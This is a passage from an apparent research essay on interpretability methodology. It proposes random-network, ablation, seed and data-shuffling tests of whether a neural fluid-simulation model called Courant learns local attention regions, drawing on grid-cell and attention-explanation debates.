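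Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained autoencoders on several versions of each:

- the trained model
- the model with its original starting weights
- models with random weights that matched the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix, with or without the trained word embeddings
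- a control in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each word's embedding

A language model described 100 features sampled from each autoencoder, based on examples, then used each description to judge whether highlighted words activated the feature. On the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. A good description of a feature was therefore not evidence that the network had learned it.

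Heap and colleagues also cite two studies that did find a difference between trained and random networks. In one, by Bricken and colleagues, the same kind of score clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers. In the other, autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. In Heap and colleagues' own smallest models, the random versions scored lower. The entropy of a feature's activity over different words also distinguished their trained networks from the random ones. Features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of words, while those in random models mostly responded to one word or a few. So the random networks' readable features were simple and probably came from the text itself.

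An untrained Courant's map of leading tokens could have contiguous regions for a similar reason, since Fourier features already give nearby positions similar vectors.

The size of the random weights matters too. Heap and colleagues found that random weights matched to the trained ones gave results closer to the trained model's than the actual starting weights did. A simple calculation suggests this effect could be large in Courant. If the scores of 64 tokens vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5, the effective number of tokens is about 56. Doubling both the query and key weights makes the scores four times as large and reduces the effective number to about 14. But the preferred tokens are still in arbitrary places, so the attention distance on the square described above stays near 0.52.

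A fall in the effective number during training is not by itself evidence of locality. A fair test also uses the attention distance, and compares the trained Courant with two random networks, one with its starting weights and one with a shuffled copy of its trained weights. If either random network has nearly the same attention distance as the trained one, most of the locality comes from the architecture. If attention is much more diffuse in both, training produced the locality. Randomising only the decoder's query and key matrices, then only the encoder, would show which part of the network learned it.

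### Comparing with the nearest anchor

Training could make attention more local by sharpening it around each anchor, without adapting it to the flow. The baseline suggested earlier, which assigns each point to its nearest anchor, gives compact, contiguous regions without any network.

Some departures from these regions are weak evidence of learned structure, because a token whose score is slightly higher everywhere has a larger region whatever the flow is doing. Suppose that at 30% of the mesh points, the highest-scoring token isn't the one whose anchor is nearest. If these points stay the same throughout the simulation, a fixed preference for certain tokens would explain them. If they change as the flow changes, the flow must be influencing how the mesh is divided, because the anchors and mesh don't move.

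Each cylinder simulation allows a natural experiment of this kind. The fluid starts at rest and speeds up during the first second, and vortex shedding develops later. Researchers could encode two snapshots from the same simulation, one before vortices form and one after, and compare the attention weights. The nearest-anchor regions are identical in both. If the trained regions also barely change, Courant has learned little more than a fixed partition.

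Some change would be unsurprising even in an untrained network, so the changes should also have a pattern that makes physical sense, such as a patch that travels downstream with a vortex. But Courant predicts one frame every ten seconds, or only four or five per shedding cycle, so tracking the patch would require combining many cycles.

Regions may also shrink where the velocity changes sharply, as in the adaptive refinement to which Kumar and colleagues compare Courant. To test this, researchers could divide the area of each token's region by the area that lies closer to its anchor than to any other, and check whether this ratio falls as the local velocity gradient rises. They should exclude points near the wall or use the model without the distance input, because that input could shrink regions near the wall without any information about the flow.

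### Changing the ingredients one by one

Neuroscientists have long argued about whether grid-cell patterns in trained networks come from the task or from the researchers' choices. Grid cells are neurons that fire whenever an animal is at any point of a hexagonal lattice covering its surroundings. They seem to help with path integration, which means tracking position by adding up one's own movements. Several teams trained recurrent networks on path integration, found hidden units with similar firing patterns, and presented this as evidence that the task itself leads to grid cells.

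Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested this by training more than 11,000 networks with different architectures, activation functions, optimisers, random seeds and forms of required output. Each network received the velocity of a simulated animal in an enclosure 2.2 metres wide. They counted a network as successful if its average error was below 10 centimetres, and as having grid cells if even one unit scored above a threshold for resemblance to a hexagonal lattice.

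Most networks learned the task, but few had grid-like units. The form of the answer made the difference:

| What the network had to output | Grid-like units |
|---|---|
| Cartesian or polar coordinates | No |
| Simulated place cells, each with a smooth bump of activity around one location | No |
| Place cells with a bump and a ring of inhibition around it, in a specific form | Yes, for some settings |
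| The same, but with varied widths and several bumps per cell, as in real place cells | No |

In the last case, the networks tracked position just as accurately without grid cells, so the task did not require them. Schaeffer and colleagues also searched mostly around settings that other teams had used to produce grid cells, so a broader search would probably have found grid cells in an even smaller share of networks.

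The ring of inhibition matters because it adds a preferred wavelength to the answers. On a line, let a target be a bump of height α₁ and width σ₁ minus a wider bump of height α₂ and width σ₂. The strength of a wave with frequency k in this target is proportional to

α₁σ₁ exp(−σ₁²k²/2) − α₂σ₂ exp(−σ₂²k²/2)

Without the second bump, the strongest component is a constant (k = 0). With two bumps of heights 1 and 0.5 and widths 1 and 2, respectively, the strongest component is a wave about 6.5 units long. A network that represents the strongest pattern in its targets will therefore learn a periodic pattern whose spacing the researchers have chosen. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that the grid-like units' spacing increased with the width of the targets.

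*A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023) defends the link between path integration and grid cells, and explains when the hexagons appear. When the targets have a ring of inhibition, many waves with the same wavelength but different directions represent them equally well. Requiring the units' activity to be non-negative favours three waves 60 degrees apart, which add up to a hexagonal lattice. In the paper's experiments, three architectures learned square lattices from broad targets without inhibition, irregular patterns from targets with inhibition, and hexagonal lattices when activity or connections also had to be non-negative.

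One of those three architectures produced hexagons without doing any path integration, which supports the critics' view that the targets and the non-negativity, not the task, caused the hexagonal pattern. Sorscher and colleagues also compared the units in one well-known earlier model with a random baseline, and found that they resembled a hexagonal lattice no better than smoothed random noise did.

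Authors of the unified theory also published a direct reply to the critics. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, describe and dispute its main points:

- **The theory already explains the failures.** The critics respond that it is a theory of the targets, and that even suitable targets often failed to produce grids in trained networks.
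- **Grid cells appear for a range of target widths.** The reply tested widths from 11 to 13 centimetres. Over a range of 8 to 20 centimetres, the critics found that grid-like units were highly sensitive to the width, even in networks as large as those in the reply.
- **Plain bumps can produce lattices too.** The critics found that the code for this used a different architecture that randomly switched off half of certain units during training. Reducing this, or changing the learning rate or optimiser, removed the lattices without harming path integration.

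In *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) conclude that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

Later work gives path integration a narrower role. In *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) point out that a theory of the brain can be right even if its results depend on the settings, since the brain could use the right ones. They consider it a more serious problem that real place cells don't seem to have the ring of inhibition. They also find that models without path integration can produce hexagonal units, but the lattices point in different directions, often 30 degrees apart. Adding path integration aligns them, as in real grid cells.

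They then varied the factors together in a small mathematical model with non-negative activity and few neurons. A linear objective keeps rewarding greater separation between positions that are already easy to tell apart, while a nonlinear one mainly rewards separating positions that are easy to confuse.

| Objective | Path integration not required | Path integration required |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells with one bump each | One group of aligned grid cells |
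| Nonlinear | Cells with several scattered bumps | Several groups of aligned grid cells |

Place cells were the best solution in all four cases when neurons outnumbered positions. So a local code can be optimal without a locality penalty. However, this objective rewards giving different positions different codes, which Courant's loss does not.

In grid cells, different ingredients explained the hexagons, their alignment and the number of groups. The same could be true of Courant. The anchors might explain why the regions are compact, the distance input might explain why one token stays at the wall, and the flow data might explain why other weights change over time. Researchers therefore need to score these properties separately.

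Researchers could start by measuring locality in the altered versions of Courant that Kumar and colleagues have already trained. In the grid-cell experiments, accuracy barely predicted whether grid-like units appeared, so the published errors of these versions can't replace measurements of locality. Kumar and colleagues also trained pipe and pump models on the whole mesh instead of only the boundary, with almost the same error as before (0.096 against 0.097 on the pipe and 0.19 against 0.18 on the pump). Measuring locality in these models would help show whether the boundary-only input made the steady contributions less compact, although the whole-mesh models still receive no information about the flow inside.

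Removing one ingredient at a time can miss a cause if another ingredient can produce the same effect. If either the anchors or the distance input were enough on its own to keep a token at the wall, removing just one would leave the token in place. Testing every combination of four ingredients, each present or absent, with three random seeds would require 48 cylinder models. At 7.1 hours each, they would take about two weeks on one graphics processor.

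Varying σ, the scale of the Fourier features, provides a test like the one on grid spacing. If doubling σ roughly halves the attention distance in the trained model, the embedding largely sets the size of the regions. If the attention distance stays the same across a range of σ but changes with the width of the vortices, the flow matters more. The area of the leading-token regions would be a poor measure because 64 regions that cover the domain always have the same average area.

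### Removing and swapping tokens

A component can look meaningful even when the network barely depends on it. In *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023) removed different units from a network trained on path integration and found that it depended on units with band-like firing patterns. The grid-like units, which had attracted most of the attention, were not crucial. According to Dorrell and Whittington, later work explains this by showing that such networks use the band-like units to track movement along separate directions, then build the grid-like units from them because the training targets favour grids. *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* describes a different network that does path integration without any grid cells.

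Language researchers had a similar argument about attention weights. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied text classifiers that give different words different attention weights. For many texts, they found very different weights that gave almost the same prediction. They concluded that the original weights could not be treated as the explanation for the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had chosen new attention weights for each text separately, although a real network has to produce all its attention weights from the same parameters. They therefore trained complete alternative networks to make the same predictions with different attention weights. They also found that equal weights worked about as well as learned ones on some tasks, so those tasks couldn't be used to test whether attention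 was informative. In another test, they transferred the learned weights to a simpler network, which generally did better with them than with equal weights. This suggested the learned weights contained useful information about the task.

Equal attention weights can't work in Courant, but very different sets of unequal weights could still give the same predictions. One could test this, along the lines of Wiegreffe and Pinter's alternative networks, by training a Courant with an extra loss term that rewards a high effective number of tokens. If it predicts just as accurately, accuracy does not require local attention. In that case, if ordinary training still produces local attention every time, something in the architecture, data or optimiser must favour it.

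Their transfer test also has a useful counterpart:

1. Save the trained attention weights at every mesh point for one moment in a simulation.
2. Keep these weights fixed, and choose new token values and an offset that fit the simulator's field as closely as possible.
3. Repeat the fit with smooth weights based only on distance from the anchors, with weights from an untrained Courant, and with trained weights from a different moment.

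If the trained weights fit the field no better than the distance-based ones, they probably contain little information about the flow. If they fit the field better at the moment they were computed for than at other moments, they follow the flow. Courant's three heads have 192 weight functions for 64 tokens, so the distance-based version also needs 192 for a fair comparison.

Neither test measures what a single token does. For that, researchers have to remove or replace one. Let y be the output of one attention head before the offset is added. Removing token k before the softmax, so that the other weights still sum to one, changes y by

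wₖ(y − vₖ) / (1 − wₖ)

The effect of removing a token depends on the values only through the difference between y and vₖ, so adding the same constant to every value doesn't change it. This makes the effect better defined than the token's contribution. But it can be misleadingly small, because removing a token has no effect if its neighbours have the same value.

Replacing a token with a realistic alternative avoids some of these problems. Serrano and colleagues did this with AROMA, using the same token from a later time. The same test is possible within a Courant simulation, because Courant's differential equation updates each token in place, so each token keeps its index over time. Swapping a token just before the decoder measures how local its direct effect is. Swapping it at the start of a prediction also includes the effect of self-attention, but some spread is then physically correct,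 because disturbances travel through real fluids. Making the same change to the flow in the simulator would show how much spread to expect.

The score also matters. In the earlier example, a token has half the attention weight in its own region, assumed here to be 1/64 of the domain, and about 0.008 everywhere else. Changing the token's value but not its key changes the field at each point in proportion to the token's weight there.

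| Measure | Share of the change inside the token's region |
|---|---|
| Squared change | 98% |
| Absolute change | 50% |

Squaring the change almost hides the weak effect on the rest of the domain. The absolute change is more informative for an engineer looking for the source of a small but widespread error. Researchers should also remove some of the 56 cylinder tokens that Kumar and colleagues do not display. If these tokens matter as much as the displayed ones and have broad effects, the published pictures show an unrepresentative part of the model.

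### Training again with another seed

A readable component is less useful if it disappears when someone retrains the model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seeds. When they trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the language model Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features appeared in both runs. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty had more overlap between seeds than those that limit the number of active features.

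In a more extreme case from the grid-cell experiments, Schaeffer and colleagues found a single network in a set of 1,086 runs that produced better grid-like units than their reference networks. Two others with the same settings but different seeds produced poor ones.

Training Courant's cylinder model with ten different seeds would take about 71 hours of computation. Researchers could then match tokens one-to-one between runs by similarity and measure how much the matched tokens' regions overlap.

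It is hard to decide how much overlap to expect by chance. Comparing random pairs of tokens is too easy a test, because two small regions chosen at random rarely overlap. But any two ways of tiling the same domain produce some good matches. Suppose two runs divide a plane into identical squares, with the second grid shifted by a random amount. The average intersection over union between each square and its best match is about 0.41, even though the runs share only the size of their tiles.

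Anchors make the problem worse, because two runs with the same anchors could produce matching regions just by sharpening attention around each anchor. A better test starts the anchor selection at a different mesh point in each run, which moves the anchors. If the regions move with them, the anchors determine the division. If a token still appears in the boundary layer or at the same place in the wake, the training data or the distance input must be responsible. Runs without the distance input would show which.

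### Changing the data and the inputs

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on shuffled labels. It can memorise its training images but can't learn what the objects look like, so a good explanation of its answers should look different from one for a network trained on the correct labels. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, one common method still showed the shape of a handwritten 3 for a network trained on shuffled labels. The shape came from the image, not from anything the network had learned about digits.

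The equivalent test for Courant is to train it on fields without local structure and check whether its tokens remain local. The simplest such data would have one pattern covering the whole domain, with only its strength varying between examples. Every pair of points would then be perfectly correlated or anticorrelated, and one number would describe each field, so none of the variation would be local. If Courant still forms many small regions, the architecture imposes them. If its attention becomes broad, the locality in the cylinder model depended on the data.

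A finer test, called phase scrambling, removes only the sharp features. Any field on a regular grid is a sum of waves, and shifting each wave by a random amount keeps its strength but destroys the alignment that produces edges and vortices. Using the same shifts for every frame of a simulation also preserves the correlations over time. The method suits grids that wrap around at the borders, but the cylinder needs the Gaussian copies described earlier. Scrambled fields may be harder to predict because they no longer satisfy the equations of fluid motion, so researchers should compare models with similar errors or train the networks to reconstruct single frames.

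Both tests change how strongly distant points are related or how sharp the fields are. To separate the architecture from the data more directly, researchers could change which points are neighbours:

1. Choose a single cylinder, so that the geometry is the same in every simulation.
2. Cut the domain into 64 blocks and rearrange them in the same way in every frame.
3. Train Courant on the new positions without the distance input.
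4. Plot the attention weights in both the new and the original layout.

If the architecture determines the regions, they will be compact in the shuffled layout, even where they join blocks from unrelated parts of the flow. If the statistics of the flow determine them, they will be scattered in the shuffled layout and compact when mapped back to the original. Jelassi and colleagues found the second result when they shuffled blocks of photographs for a vision transformer. Courant's low-frequency Fourier features make scattered regions hard to represent, so its regions are more likely to be compact in the shuffled layout, at least with the standard σ. The blocks would need to be fairly large, or Courant might fail to learn the shuffled flow.

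To test what the token at the wall responds to, researchers could examine the model trained without the distance input. They could also give the standard model false distances at prediction time, as if there were a second wall elsewhere in the fluid, while leaving the tokens and positions unchanged. If the token's attention weight also rises around the imaginary wall, the token responds to the distance value. If the weight stays at the cylinder, the token uses position or information from the flow. The false distances would be unlike anything in the training data, so the location of the attention would be more informative than the predicted velocity.

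### What each explanation predicts

The explanations can also be true of different tokens, so this table should include the full range of results across tokens as well as the average.

| Test | Attention is mostly diffuse | The architecture imposes locality | Training adapts the regions to the flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | The trained model also has a high effective number of tokens | Random weights give a similar attention distance | The trained model is much more local than either random version |
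| Nearest anchor | Leading tokens may match it but have little of the weight | Regions match it throughout the simulation | Regions on the same mesh change with the flow |
| Changing σ | Attention stays broad at every scale | Attention distance falls as σ rises | Attention distance depends more on the size of flow structures |
| Removing anchors or the shared embedding | Little change | Locality weakens or disappears | Much of the locality remains |
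| Fitting fields with fixed weights | Fit may be good, but broad functions produce it | No better than distance-based weights | Best for the moment the weights come from |
| Swapping one token | Much of the absolute change is far away | Change stays around the token's anchor | Change stays within a flow structure, even as it moves |
| New seed and moved anchors | No consistent regions | Regions move with the anchors | Some tokens return to the same flow structures |
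| Fields with one global pattern | Attention stays broad | Regions stay small | Attention becomes broader |
| Rearranged blocks | Broad in both layouts | Compact in the new layout | Compact in the original layout |
| False wall distance | No clear ring at either wall | A ring appears at the false wall | The token stays at the real boundary layer |
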